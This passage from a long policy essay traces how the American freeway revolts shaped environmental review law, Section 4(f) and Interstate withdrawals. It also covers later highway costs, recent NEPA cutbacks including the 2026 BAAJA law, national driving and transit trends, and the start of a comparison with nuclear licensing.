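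Brooks and Liscow call that wider change the rise of citizen voice, meaning the movements, laws and court doctrines that, from about 1970, let citizens influence government decisions directly. They trace it to the environmental movement, the civil rights movement and the growing organization of homeowners. Freeway opponents belonged to all three, so it is impossible to say exactly how much of the change the revolts caused. From the evidence, I think Congress would have passed something like the 1969 Act without the freeway revolts, but Section 4(f) and the two-hearing rule would probably not exist. The revolts had more effect on how people used the Act than on its passage. In its first years, road projects produced more impact statements than any other kind of federal action, and neighborhood groups that had already spent years fighting a road were ready to read them.

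### Overton Park

Overton Park covers 342 acres near the center of Memphis. In 1971 it had a zoo, a golf course, an outdoor theater and 170 acres of forest. Interstate 40 was to cross it on six lanes, in a strip 250 to 450 feet wide along an old bus road. The highway would destroy 26 acres and cut the zoo off from the rest of the park. The Bureau of Public Roads approved the route in 1956 and federal officials reaffirmed it in 1966, before Section 4(f) existed. Secretary of Transportation Alan Boyd accepted it again in 1968, and his successor, John Volpe, approved the final route and design in November 1969. Neither explained why no other route would do. By then the state had bought the land on both sides of the park and paid the city $2 million for the strip inside it.

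The group Citizens to Preserve Overton Park and other conservationists sued, arguing that the road could go north or south of the park, or through a tunnel under it. The government answered with affidavits that officials had prepared for the lawsuit, and two lower courts accepted them. The Supreme Court reversed their decisions on March 2, 1971.

Both sides in the case agreed that an alternative was "feasible" if engineers could soundly build it. The government argued that "prudent" let the secretary weigh the loss of parkland against cost, safety and any other factor. Justice Thurgood Marshall (1971) rejected that reading in *Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe*. He reasoned that a park will nearly always look like the best place for a road, since the public already owns the land and nobody has to leave a home or business. If those considerations counted equally with the park, Congress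 would have had no reason to pass the law. So the secretary could approve a park route only if the alternatives presented "unique problems", or if their cost or disruption reached "extraordinary magnitudes".

Marshall conceded in a footnote that the legislative history was ambiguous and that the committee reports tended to support the government, but the Court relied on the text instead.

He then set out how judges should check such decisions, and this had the wider effect. A court had to ask whether the secretary had stayed within the choices Congress allowed, whether he had considered the relevant factors without a clear error of judgment, and whether he had followed the required procedure. The review should be "thorough, probing, in-depth", and it had to rely on the record before the secretary when he decided, not on explanations written later for a lawsuit. But a judge could not replace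 the agency's judgment with his own. A commentator in the Environmental Law Reporter (1971) quickly recognized that this applied, in varying degrees, to every citizens' suit against officials' environmentally destructive decisions.

The ruling sent the case back for a review of the full record but did not forbid the road. In January 1972 the trial judge returned the decision to Volpe, and the process took another nine years. Adams (1978) gave Congress a dated account of most of that period in *Statement of Brock Adams, Secretary of Transportation*. Tennessee and the Federal Highway Administration wrote an impact statement, held another hearing and concluded that the original route was the right one. They submitted the statement on January 12, 1973. Six days later Volpe, who had approved the same road in 1969, rejected the route under Section 4(f).

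Volpe (1973) listed possible alternatives, among them a railroad corridor and better public transportation, but endorsed none. Tennessee sued to make the secretary name a route the state could build. In 1974 an appeals court ruled that he had no such duty and that the state had to make a proposal, which left him free to keep rejecting whatever the state proposed.

Two more secretaries upheld the refusal before Adams did in 1977. One of them, William Coleman, said in 1975 that he would accept a full tunnel that met certain conditions. Tennessee instead proposed partly covered trenches, because a tunnel would cost too much to build, light, ventilate and police. In early 1978 the governor offered to consider a tunnel if the federal government paid the extra cost, which the law did not allow. The Tennessee Magazine puts the cost of the tunnel route as high as $320 million. In January 1981 a new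 governor, Lamar Alexander, asked to drop the segment. Federal officials agreed within eight days, and Interstate 40 moved to an existing loop around the north side of the city.

Residents of Memphis and North Nashville fought the same highway in Tennessee, and the same appeals court ruled against both. Nashville's residents had good lawyers, including Jack Greenberg, who ran the NAACP Legal Defense Fund. The state had bought land for the road in both cities, including nearly all it needed in Nashville. The main difference was the law. Nashville's residents relied on a duty to hold a hearing and on a charge of racial discrimination that the judges thought unproved, while the Memphis group could rely on Section 4(f), a statute that limited what the secretary could approve. The Sixth Circuit noted that the Nashville road would destroy a public park used mostly by Black residents, but its opinion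 did not discuss Section 4(f), which had come into force that April.

Adams told Congress that Section 4(f) had stopped few contested highways. He thought it worked earlier in the process, because planners had learned to avoid parks and proposed few projects that took much parkland. He called the Memphis dispute and a similar one in San Antonio unusual, because both roads were planned before the law passed. Congress ended the San Antonio dispute by passing special legislation that made an exception for that one road.

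### Trading a freeway for other projects

Every rule so far made a freeway harder to approve. The 1973 highway act made one easier to give up.

An earlier law, from January 1968, had let states displace construction by dropping an Interstate segment and using its mileage for another Interstate elsewhere. According to FHWA, California applied mileage it had withdrawn in San Francisco to the Century Freeway in Los Angeles, which was also contested. Money left over from San Francisco's canceled routes, $50.8 million, helped pay for a bypass around Tampa, Florida.

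Under the 1973 act, a governor and the local governments concerned could jointly ask to withdraw an unbuilt urban segment. If the segment was not essential to the national network, the secretary could agree, and the area could spend an equal amount of federal money on public transit. The revolts clearly led to this provision. In 1971 environmental groups had founded the Highway Action Coalition, which united local campaigns to demand that highway money be available for transit. Residents could not, however, compel their elected officials to request a withdrawal.

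The Mount Hood Freeway, a five-mile road planned through southeast Portland, would have removed about 1% of the city's housing, mainly for the benefit of commuters from farther east. Neil Goldschmidt, who wanted transit instead, was elected mayor in 1972. In 1973 a citizens' group called STOP sued over the draft impact statement, and in February 1974 a federal judge ruled that the state had broken its own rules in choosing the location. Edner and Arrington describe the ruling as an important hiatus. The county withdrew its support that month, and the city council did so in July. An attempt to put the freeway to a popular vote failed on legal grounds, according to the Oregon Encyclopedia.

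The regional planning council that federal rules had encouraged also mattered. Goldschmidt chaired it, and its weighted voting gave him fifteen votes, so he needed only the county and one other member to control it. But the planning rules also hindered him, because the official regional plan still included the freeway. Federal highway officials considered withdrawing the council's certification, which could have cut off transportation money. The council wrote an interim plan to replace the official one.

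The governor who had announced the withdrawal left office before filing it, and his successor, Robert Straub, worried about losing construction jobs in a recession. The solution was a trade that helped to build Interstate 205, another contested freeway. Glenn Jackson, the chairman of the state transportation commission, supported canceling the Mount Hood in return for progress on Interstate 205 and a wider Banfield Freeway. Don Clark, a county official who had helped to delay Interstate 205, dropped his opposition once its design left room for transit.

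Straub filed the request in July 1975. Portland then asked the federal government to delay approving it because a bill in Congress would let cities spend the money on roads as well as transit and would increase the amount as construction costs rose. The city hired a lobbyist to help pass the bill. The federal government approved the request on May 3, 1976, just before the bill became law, but the better terms still applied.

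Published figures for the money from Portland's canceled Mt. Hood Freeway differ widely because the amount kept growing. FHWA gives a base value of $145.5 million, the Oregon Encyclopedia gives about $180 million, and TriMet's *The Death of the Mt. Hood Freeway* gives $500 million. The largest figure is close to FHWA's final total for Portland, $517.8 million, which also covers a second canceled freeway and unbuilt bus lanes. Portland's first light rail line opened in September 1986, but about two-thirds of the money went to roads.

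That was common. FHWA's records show how differently cities divided the money:

| Withdrawal area | Spent on roads ($ million) | Spent on transit ($ million) | Transit share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacramento | 0.0 | 96.3 | 100% |
| Philadelphia | 135.7 | 343.8 | 72% |
| New York City | 1,045.2 | 819.1 | 44% |
| Portland | 342.2 | 174.4 | 34% |
| Memphis | 248.7 | 37.0 | 13% |
| San Francisco (1981 withdrawal) | 85.0 | 2.7 | 3% |

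Nationally, federal officials approved 50 withdrawals totaling 343 miles, less than 1% of the planned Interstate System. The withdrawals made $8.2 billion available for substitute roads and $6.7 billion for transit. Without the revolts, most of the transit money would have gone into freeways. But money from canceled freeways more often went to other roads than to rail or bus lines, especially after 1976, when Congress allowed that choice.

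### Why courts enforce the procedure and not the outcome

The 1969 Act requires agencies to study and disclose environmental harm but sets no limit on that harm, so the judge in Portland did not, and could not, rule under it that the Mount Hood Freeway was a bad idea. In 1980, in *Strycker's Bay Neighborhood Council v. Karlen*, a dispute over low-income housing in Manhattan, the Supreme Court held that once an agency has considered the environmental consequences, a court has nothing further to decide under the Act. In 1989, in a case about a proposed ski resort in Washington State, the Court held that the Act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

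There are decent reasons for this. Choosing between a road and a neighborhood means ranking things that people value differently. Voters can remove a mayor or governor who ranks them badly, but not a federal judge. Judges also know less than agencies about traffic or drainage. When Congress wants a particular value to take priority, it can write that into law, as it did for parks.

A group can therefore win its lawsuit and the road may still be built, because an agency that loses over a defective statement can correct it and make the same choice again. The group gains time and documents that the agency would not otherwise have published. In Portland the time was enough, because a mayor, a county board and eventually a governor used it to put together an alternative. Opponents without such allies might gain only a delay and a longer statement.

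A lawsuit of this kind must also challenge a federal decision. Urban Interstates always involved one because they used federal money. A data center that a private company builds on private land with its own money often involves no federal decision, and then the 1969 Act does not apply.

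## What the review requirements later cost

By the 1980s a new mile of Interstate cost about three times as much as in the 1960s, after adjusting for inflation. Costs began to rise around when the review requirements took effect. How much the requirements contributed matters beyond highways, because many writers now argue that the rules freeway opponents won make train lines, housing and wind farms too slow and expensive to build.

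### The price of a mile

Brooks and Liscow assembled one of the first long records of what states spent on Interstates. They copied each state's annual spending from federal yearbooks going back to 1956 and divided it by the miles the state opened. The spending covers land, engineering and construction but not repairs.

States pay for a road before it opens, so dividing a year's spending by the miles opened that year would not match the miles with the money spent on them. Brooks and Liscow estimated the usual lag, then matched the miles opened in a given year with 45% of that year's spending, 38% of the previous year's and 17% of the year before that. They also grouped the years into six-year periods, from 1958–1963 to 1988–1993, because states often spent money in years when they opened no miles.

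In 2016 dollars, a mile cost about $8.5 million in the first period and about $16 million more in the mid-1980s. A companion study, *Can America Reduce Highway Spending?* (Brooks and Liscow 2021), gives rounded figures of $8.75 million a mile through 1969 and $25 million by the 1980s. When Brooks and Liscow tested each year as a possible turning point, only 1969 and 1970 showed a significant upward change in the trend.

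The increase probably did not come from states building the easy miles first. Brooks and Liscow adjusted for fixed differences between states and for steep land, water and wetlands, and dense population, which engineers expect to make a road expensive. The rise hardly changed. States had also started wherever they had plans and staff ready, not necessarily where building was easiest.

These adjustments can't fully separate the effects of expensive locations from those of local opposition. Some of the most disputed urban segments opened last, and population density doesn't measure how strongly neighbors opposed them. Part of the increase may therefore be the cost of settling disputes that began before 1970.

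### What accounts for the rise

To compare possible causes, Brooks and Liscow used a method from labor economics called the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. It splits the difference between two periods into two parts:

change in cost per mile = B(before) × [X(after) − X(before)] + X(after) × [B(after) − B(before)]

Here X is the average level of some factor, such as family income near the road, and B is how much the cost of a mile rose with each unit of that factor. The first part is the expected increase if the factor grew but its link to cost stayed as it was before 1970. For example, if each extra $1,000 of income had gone with $200,000 more per mile before 1970, and income then rose by $10,000, the first part would be $2 million. The second part is the rest of the increase, including any change in the link.

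Adjusted for terrain and density, the average mile cost $5.9 million more from 1970 onward than before. The percentages below show the first part of the equation as a share of that increase.

| Factor | Share of the increase it accounts for |
|---|---|
| Three measures of construction pay, together | about 6% (not statistically significant) |
| Family income | 31% |
| Home values | 51% |
| Income and home values together | 53% |
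| Court cases about land use | 38% |
| Land-use cases, income and home values together | 65% |

Pay explains very little of the rise in the cost per mile, and prices of concrete, steel and machinery rose much less than that cost. Land doesn't seem to explain it either, since buying land and doing the early engineering took less than 18% of spending in much of the period, and that share fell over time. States seem to have used more labor and material in each mile, rather than paying much more for the same amounts.

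Income and home values account for about half of the increase, and Brooks and Liscow offer two explanations that both fit the data. Richer people may want quieter, better-looking roads and be willing to pay for them, as they do with other goods. Or they may be better at getting what they want from officials, whether or not it is worth the money.

The figure of one half is also less certain than it looks because it depends on the link between income and cost before 1970. When Brooks and Liscow estimated that link separately for each period, they found no statistically significant relationship before 1970 and a strong one afterward. They acknowledge in a footnote that the two methods give different results. The separate estimates fit better with a change in residents' influence than with a steady preference for better roads.

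### Why the link to citizen voice is only suggestive

The rise of citizen voice could have raised costs by making agencies spend more on studies and lawyers, or by leading them to build more expensive roads to satisfy the neighbors. Brooks and Liscow think the second effect was much more important, because most of the money went to construction.

Interstate 696 in suburban Detroit shows how this happened. The state built one part in the 1960s with little resistance. Another part, which opened in the 1980s, would divide a largely Jewish community, whose residents fought it for decades with lawsuits and the new federal laws. The state eventually agreed to build that whole part below ground level, put three 700-foot plazas over it, and add noise walls and a network of footpaths. It also hired a rabbi as a consultant. That part cost three times as much as the first.

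Similar changes occurred nationally. The share of Interstate miles with an elevated section rose by 28% after 1970, and routes became less straight. States built almost no noise walls before the early 1970s, but the area they added each year grew steadily after that. A noise wall costs roughly $2 million per mile.

The evidence from lawsuits is harder to interpret. For each state, Brooks and Liscow counted the court cases per person that contained the phrase "land use". They attribute about a quarter of the cost increase to the growth in these cases in their introduction, but 38% in their detailed results. The cases overlap heavily with income and home values, and adding them to those two factors raises the explained share by only 12 percentage points. The count also includes zoning disputes that had nothing to do with highways, so it is probably best read as a rough measure of how readily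 people in a state went to court over land.

Federal law applied everywhere, so it also has difficulty explaining the differences between states. Delaware spent just over $50 million a mile and North Dakota about $3 million. Terrain and density explain some of this variation, but less after 1970 than before. States with high Medicare spending per patient also tended to have expensive Interstates, and Brooks and Liscow suggest that something like a habit of litigation or well-connected residents may explain both. If so, the review requirements gave people a tool that residents of some states used much more than residents of others.

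Other causes remain possible. Brooks and Liscow found no significant role for the number of local governments, competition among builders or states' credit ratings, but their measures were coarse. They could not test whether contracting methods changed, or whether states lost economies of scale as the program shrank. In the published version (2023), they still describe the evidence for citizen voice as "suggestive".

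Even a firm link would not show that the extra spending was wasted. States could have started paying for damage they used to leave to the neighborhoods. States with higher Interstate spending also had fewer road deaths, though that is only a correlation. Because the federal government paid 90% of the cost, a state could satisfy an organized suburb by building a plaza and paying a tenth of the price. Without the federal money, the same residents might have got much less, even with the same rights.

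### How long reviews take, and how often they end in court

The environmental impact statement is the slowest kind of federal review. The Council on Environmental Quality found that statements finished from 2010 through 2018 took an average of 4.5 years from the first announcement to the decision. The median was 3.5 years; a minority of very long reviews pulled the average up. The council's January 2025 update showed that the median for recent statements had fallen below three years, but the White House still gives 4.5 years as the average for an energy project.

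The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, estimated in 2014 that less than 1% of federal environmental reviews were impact statements. About 95% were categorical exclusions, short determinations that a type of action normally does no significant harm.

Lawsuits over environmental reviews are rare overall but common against the large energy projects that critics of the process care about most. In *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (2020), John Ruple and Kayla Race found about one lawsuit for every 450 reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) between 2001 and 2013. Resources for the Future, a research institute, looked only at solar and wind projects that had completed full impact statements. It found that opponents sued over nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting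 Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026).

The projects that opponents challenged took 53 months to start operating, and the others took 38. Lawsuits may not have caused the whole 15-month difference, because people tend to sue over the most contentious projects, which would probably have moved slowly anyway. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favors faster building, examined 387 cases that federal appeals courts decided from 2013 to 2022. Agencies won 71% of the cases about energy projects, and Joule Post reports an average delay of 3.9 years. That average covers only disputes that reached an appeals court, which are the longest ones, and work sometimes continues during a lawsuit.

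A lawsuit can delay a developer for years even when the government wins. But agencies lost almost three in ten of these energy cases, so a substantial number of challenges had merit.

### The critique of procedure

Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, made an influential case against this system in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019). He disputes a common assumption among lawyers that more procedure makes government more legitimate and protects the public from industry. Bagley argues that people judge a government partly by whether it is capable, prompt and fair, and that each added procedure makes it slower. Procedures also help whoever can afford lawyers, often the businesses an agency is supposed to regulate.

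Marc Dunkelman argues in *Why Nothing Works* (2025) that American progressives have always had two impulses, one to give officials enough power to do large things and the other to protect people from officials with too much power. The highway and urban renewal projects of the 1950s and 1960s discredited the first impulse. Since then, so many groups have gained the ability to block a project that often nobody can decide to build it. His examples include the decades of failed plans for New York's Penn Station and the struggle to bring Canadian hydropower to New England.

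In *Abundance* (2025), the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson apply a similar argument to housing, clean energy and transit. They accept that the environmental laws of the 1970s responded to real harms. But they argue that rules written to stop bad projects also delay good ones, which is a problem for a country that must build a great deal to replace its power system. One of their main examples is California's high-speed railway, which voters approved in 2008 and still carries no passengers.

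The freeway revolts offer some support for this view. Portland's light rail line, one of the projects that replaced the Mount Hood Freeway, spent about five years in planning and review before federal officials approved it. The law made no exception for a project whose supporters had just defeated a road. Brooks and Liscow's finding that income began to affect costs only after 1970 also fits Bagley's point about who benefits from procedure. North Nashville residents lost homes and businesses to clearance in the 1960s, while suburban Detroit got plazas in the 1980s.

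State review laws usually affect housing more than the federal Act does, because private homes on private land seldom need a federal decision. California's 1970 review law covers many private projects that need a local permit, and opponents of new apartments have often used it to sue. In June 2025 the state exempted most housing within existing urban areas from the law.

### Other causes of delay, and the harm that roads did

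Defenders of review argue that critics blame it for delays that have other causes. In a 2012 review of the evidence on federally funded highways, Linda Luther, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, found that funding, local priorities, local opposition or changes in the plans stalled projects more often than federal environmental requirements did. An impact statement can stay open for years while a state looks for money, and the council's figures include all of that time in the length of the review.

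Energy projects also face delays in connecting to the electricity grid. At the end of 2024, developers were waiting for permission to connect about 2,290 gigawatts of generation and storage, nearly twice the capacity of all existing US power plants, according to Berkeley Lab figures cited by Joule Post. The typical project that opened between 2018 and 2024 started operating about 4.5 years after it requested a connection. Faster environmental review would not shorten the grid studies required before a project can connect.

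Comparisons with other countries also weaken the case that review by itself makes building expensive. European Union law has required environmental assessments since the 1980s, yet the Transit Costs Project at New York University found in 2023 that Italian cities build subways for a fraction of what New York pays. It attributed the difference largely to oversized stations, inefficient use of labor, and agencies that lack the staff to manage their contractors. But courts play a larger part in enforcing reviews in the United States than in most other countries, so the comparison doesn't rule out that the American form of review raises costs.

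The other main reply is that cost per mile leaves out the harm to people living near the road. When a state routed a cheap elevated road through a neighborhood, the people who stayed lived with noise, fumes and streets that no longer went through, none of which appeared in the highway budget. Brinkman and Lin estimated this harm with a model of the Chicago area in which people choose where to live by weighing housing costs, access to jobs and the quality of the neighborhood. They inferred the quality of each neighborhood from where people actually lived, together with rents and commutes.

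Brinkman and Lin estimated that the amenities of a neighborhood right beside a freeway were 17.5% lower than they would otherwise have been, with the loss fading over the next few miles. Residents there would need substantially cheaper housing, or much better access to jobs, to be as well off as they would be without the road, but the 17.5% is not itself a fall in house prices. They also calculated that burying or covering freeways would bring large benefits, concentrated near downtown, where the most people live close to the road.

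By that estimate, some of the expensive features that residents won after 1970 were probably worth the money. The estimate comes from one model of one region, and it can't show whether the plazas over Interstate 696 were worth their cost. But it suggests that the true cost of a freeway mile in the 1960s was higher than $8.75 million, especially in cities.

### How Congress, the courts and the White House cut review back

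Critics of review have won most of the recent arguments in Washington. The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023, a law about the federal debt limit, amended the 1969 Act. The amendments limit an impact statement to 150 pages, or 300 for an unusually complex project, and give an agency two years to finish it. The shorter environmental assessment is limited to 75 pages and one year. Appendices don't count toward the page limits, and agencies can extend the deadlines after consulting the applicant. If an agency misses a deadline, the applicant can go to court.

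In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court narrowed what environmental impact statements must cover. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of northeastern Utah. The federal board that approved the railway had written a statement of more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court had overturned the approval, partly because the board had not fully examined the oil drilling and refining that the railway would encourage.

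The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent, though three justices gave narrower reasons. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, called the Act "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". The Court held that an agency does not have to study the effects of separate projects, such as new wells or refineries, that it has no power to regulate. It also held that judges must give agencies substantial deference on a study's scope and level of detail. The Court had required much closer review in the Overton Park case.

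In January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked the 1977 order under which the Council on Environmental Quality had issued binding rules for all federal agencies, and the council withdrew the rules that April. Each agency now writes its own procedures, and several no longer promise to publish a draft statement for public comment, a step that had been standard since 1978.

Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) on September 30, 2026. The Senate passed it 62–33 on November 19, the House passed it 249–176 on December 1, and Trump signed it on December 3. Its largest change to the 1969 Act concerns lawsuits.

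| | Before BAAJA | Under BAAJA |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for suing over a review | Up to six years | 150 days |
| Who can sue | Anyone the decision harms, over an issue that anyone raised in comments | Only people who raised that issue in their own comments and who allege direct harm |
| Where the case begins | Usually a federal district court | A federal appeals court |
| What a judge can do about a flawed review | Cancel the approval or halt construction | Send the review back for correction while the approval stays in force |

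The new deadline may matter less than its length suggests. Bookbinder (2026), in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a legal memo that strongly opposes the bill, concedes that 150 days is enough for anyone who has followed the process. He considers the last change in the table much more serious, because an agency has little reason to write a good study if a court can't stop a project over a bad one. Sankar (2026), in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, makes the same argument for the environmental law group Earthjustice. But Bookbinder adds that courts had already become reluctant to cancel permits over poor studies, because they expected the agency to reach the same decision again.

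The Act also reduces the number of reviews by widening the list of federal actions that need none and letting an equivalent state or tribal review replace the federal one (Congressional Research Service, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026*, 2026). Agencies have until June 1, 2027 to rewrite their procedures. Penalties for missing deadlines include barring the agency's head from traveling more than 25 miles from the office on official business until the work is finished.

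BAAJA's supporters included groups that had often used or defended environmental review. Renewable energy companies, oil and gas companies, major business groups and many unions backed it (Geman, 2026, *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*). Renewable developers particularly wanted protection for permits they already held, because the Trump administration had been obstructing their projects. Many large environmental groups opposed the bill, and most House Democrats voted against it. In *Twelve Provisions That Should Not Become Law* (2026), a letter to Senate Democrats, scholars of environmental and energy law complained that the Senate had held no hearing on the bill. Some Democrats wanted to wait and write a better bill after taking control of Congress in 2027 (Geman, 2026, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*).

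Federal agencies must still study environmental harm and publish their findings, nearly 57 years after the duty began. But opponents have lost most of their ability to stop a project by showing that an agency did the study badly. The rules lost support partly because they applied equally to highways and wind farms, so companies and unions that wanted to build clean energy had the same reasons to dislike the process as highway departments had in the 1970s.

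The narrower rules that came more directly out of the freeway revolts have fared better. States must still hold hearings on federally funded highways. The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), the November text of BAAJA, has no section devoted to Section 4(f), the rule on parks. A group like the one in Memphis can therefore still argue that a decision is itself illegal, as well as that the study behind it is poor.

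Neighborhoods without such a rule have lost time as well as a legal remedy. Bookbinder points out that a long review gave opponents a chance to organize and inform the public, whatever the study contained. Delay gave many freeway opponents the same chance in the 1960s, and shorter deadlines now leave less time for it.

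## What the revolts changed about the car, with nuclear power as a comparison

Freeway opponents stopped some roads, won procedures that outlasted their campaigns and probably made later roads more expensive. It is less clear that they changed the car itself or how much Americans use it. Nuclear power is a useful comparison because many people believe local opposition stopped it, at least in some countries.

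### The miles that states dropped and the miles they built

The revolts changed the routes of the Interstates much more than their total mileage. The 1956 Act provided for 41,000 miles. States had opened 41,120 miles by 1980 and 46,873 by 2005, according to *How Many Interstate Programs Were There?* (Weiss 2008), a paper by a federal highway official. Some of the extra miles were existing divided highways that states upgraded, and Congress enlarged the system in 1968 and 1973. Cities and states withdrew only 343 miles under the 1973 highway act.

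A January 1968 law let states trade one Interstate segment for another, which gave them a way to drop disputed roads but also enlarged the network. The law provided 200 extra miles, later 500, to make the trades easier. Federal Highway Administration records show that eight states gave up 93.6 miles and that the program added 481 miles of new Interstate. Louisiana dropped a 34-mile route at New Orleans and designated 187 miles of Interstate 49 through the middle of the state.

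Until November 1978, when a state withdrew miles, federal officials could also assign them to another state. Officials later withdrew roads in Indianapolis, Waterloo, Duluth and Omaha that had received their mileage this way.

Southern California is the clearest case of an unfinished freeway plan. By 2004 the region had only about 61% of the network that planners adopted in 1947, because of local opposition and a shortage of money in the 1970s. In 1999 Greater Los Angeles had 0.419 freeway lane-miles per 1,000 residents, compared with an average of 0.613 for American metropolitan areas. Most people there still travel by car.

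Construction slowed too. States opened about 6,000 miles between 1970 and 1975, nearly as many in the next five years, and only 2,468 between 1980 and 1985. Weiss links the slowdown to rising costs, but there was also less left to build.

### Driving and transit since 1956

Americans drove 631 billion vehicle-miles in 1956 (*Annual Vehicle Distance Traveled in Miles and Related Data, 1936*, 1997) and about 3,324 billion in 2025, more than five times as many (Federal Highway Administration, *Traffic Volume Trends*, 2026). The table below combines Weiss's mileage with travel figures from the Federal Highway Administration's *Annual Vehicle-Miles of Travel, 1957* (2024) and commuting figures from the Department of Energy.

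| Year | Interstate miles open | All vehicle travel (billion miles) | Share of travel on Interstates | Commuters using transit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 29,335 | 1,110 | 15% | 8.9% |
| 1980 | 41,120 | 1,527 | 19% | 6.4% |
| 1990 | 45,074 | 2,144 | 22% | 5.3% |
| 2000 | 46,427 | 2,747 | 24% | 4.7% |

By 2023 Interstates carried 26% of all travel. Travel on urban Interstates, the kind the revolts opposed, had grown sevenfold since 1970, although part of that increase reflects cities spreading over once-rural land.

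By a rough calculation, the withdrawn roads could have carried only a small share of national traffic. In 2005 the average mile of Interstate carried about 15.5 million vehicle-miles. If the 343 withdrawn miles had each carried four times that much, their traffic would have been about 21 billion vehicle-miles, or 0.7% of the national total, and much of it would have come from other roads. The calculation leaves out freeways that cities stopped before the 1973 act or that were never part of the Interstate System, but even several times as many miles would have carried a small share of the total.

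The effect on a particular city could be larger. In *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (2011), the economists Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner found that driving in a metropolitan area rises roughly in proportion to its Interstate lane-miles. So a city that refused a freeway probably has less driving than it would if it had built the road.

National driving grew by about 4% a year from 1956 to 1970 and by about 3% a year over the next two decades. It fell in 1974, 1979 and 1980, during the two oil crises. *Emerging Travel Behavior Insights From National Surveys and Count Data* (Polzin, Batur and Pendyala, 2026) links the long postwar growth to rising car ownership, more women in paid work, the baby boom, and the growth of suburbs and the low-density South and West. None of these depended on a particular downtown freeway.

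Driving per person peaked in 2005 and has not exceeded that level since. This is the change that looks most like a limit on the car, but the freeway revolts are an unlikely cause because they had ended about thirty years earlier. Polzin and his colleagues think that online communication has replaced some trips, and that cheaper flights may have replaced some long drives.

Commuting did not shift from cars to transit. The share of commuters using transit had already fallen from 12.1% in 1960 to 8.9% by 1970. It was about 5% in 2019 and 3.7% in 2024, after many people began working from home. Roughly 3 million of the 7.8 million people who commuted by transit in 2019 lived in the New York area, according to the Census Bureau (2021).

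Transit accounted for 1.8% of all trips in 1990, 2.5% in 2017 and 1.5% in 2022, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Summary of Travel Trends*. Private vehicles accounted for 87% in 2022. The survey's methods changed over time and the 2022 sample was small, so the changes between those years are uncertain, but transit's share was clearly small in all three.

### Money, and changes to the car itself

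Withdrawals made $6.7 billion available for transit, but that figure overstates how much money moved away from highways. Weiss explains that the transit grants came from the general treasury, not from the Highway Trust Fund. When a city withdrew a freeway, federal officials removed the freeway's cost from the national estimate that determined each state's share of Interstate construction money. Other states' shares then rose, and the highway money went to Interstates elsewhere.

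The power to make these exchanges was also temporary. Congress barred most withdrawals after September 1983, and the Department of Transportation eventually removed the regulations because the law behind them no longer existed. The trust fund, however, stayed open to other uses. Highway opponents had campaigned for this, and the 1973 act allowed some of the fund's money to go to transit. A 1982 law then gave transit its own account within the fund, which still receives 2.86 cents of the federal tax on each gallon of gasoline. This is probably the revolts' most durable national effect on the direction of transportation, although nearly all the rest of the 18.4-cent tax goes to highways.

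Cars changed a good deal in these years, but for reasons other than the revolts. Congress required federal safety standards for new cars in 1966, steep cuts in exhaust pollution in 1970 and better fuel economy in 1975. These laws applied to manufacturers, so they affected every new car wherever its owner drove it. Passenger cars averaged 13.5 miles per gallon in 1970 and 16.0 in 1980, helped by both the 1975 law and high fuel prices. Freeway protesters and supporters of these laws belonged to some of the same movements, but blocking a freeway did not require carmakers to change their cars.

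### Freeway removal as a delayed effect

The lasting results of the revolts were mostly local. They saved neighborhoods, kept roads out of parks, and led to a few rail lines. Some cities have since removed freeways that states had already built. Portland closed Harbor Drive, a riverside expressway, in 1974 and replaced it with a park. Milwaukee tore down its Park East Freeway in 2002, and Rochester began filling in part of its Inner Loop in 2014.

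Earlier protest sometimes made removal easier because it left freeways unfinished. San Francisco's 1959 vote stopped the Embarcadero Freeway partway along the waterfront, so it never reached the Golden Gate Bridge and carried less traffic than planners had intended. In 1986, voters still rejected a proposal to remove it. The Loma Prieta earthquake damaged it in 1989, and the city chose to demolish it instead of repairing it. Milwaukee's Park East was also unfinished, part of a downtown loop that opponents had stopped in the 1970s. Both cities replaced the elevated road with a boulevard.

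Highway removal is a weaker effect of the revolts than it may seem, because it usually happens when an old structure needs expensive repairs and through traffic has another route. Syracuse is replacing an elevated part of Interstate 81 with a boulevard, and through traffic will use an existing bypass. Texas officials rejected a proposal to remove Interstate 345 in Dallas because they expected congestion, and they are rebuilding Interstate 35 in Austin despite widespread opposition.

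Congress provided $1 billion in 2021 to reconnect neighborhoods that highways had divided and about $3 billion more in 2022 for similar work. In 2025 it canceled the part of the second sum that agencies had not yet committed. The country has 4.2 million miles of public road and 298 million registered vehicles, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Our Nation's Highways 2026* (2026). It has completed a few dozen highway removals at most.

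### How opponents could reach a nuclear plant

Opponents of a nuclear reactor could challenge it in federal licensing hearings, an opportunity that freeway opponents did not have. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required a utility to get a federal construction permit for each reactor, and then an operating license when the reactor was nearly finished. The Atomic Energy Commission, which also promoted nuclear power, issued both until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) replaced it as regulator. The law required a hearing before the agency issued a construction permit. People the plant would affect could join the case, question the utility's witnesses and appeal to a federal court. They could ask for another hearing before the agency issued the operating license, after the utility had spent most of the money.

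In 1971 a local dispute changed the rules for every reactor in the country. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland argued that the Atomic Energy Commission was evading the National Environmental Policy Act. Under the commission's rules, hearing boards had to ignore environmental questions unless someone raised them, and accept other agencies' certificates, such as those on water quality, without making their own assessment. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission*, a federal appeals court held that the commission had to weigh environmental costs itself at every important stage. Judge Skelly Wright wrote that the commission's reading "makes a mockery" of the Act.

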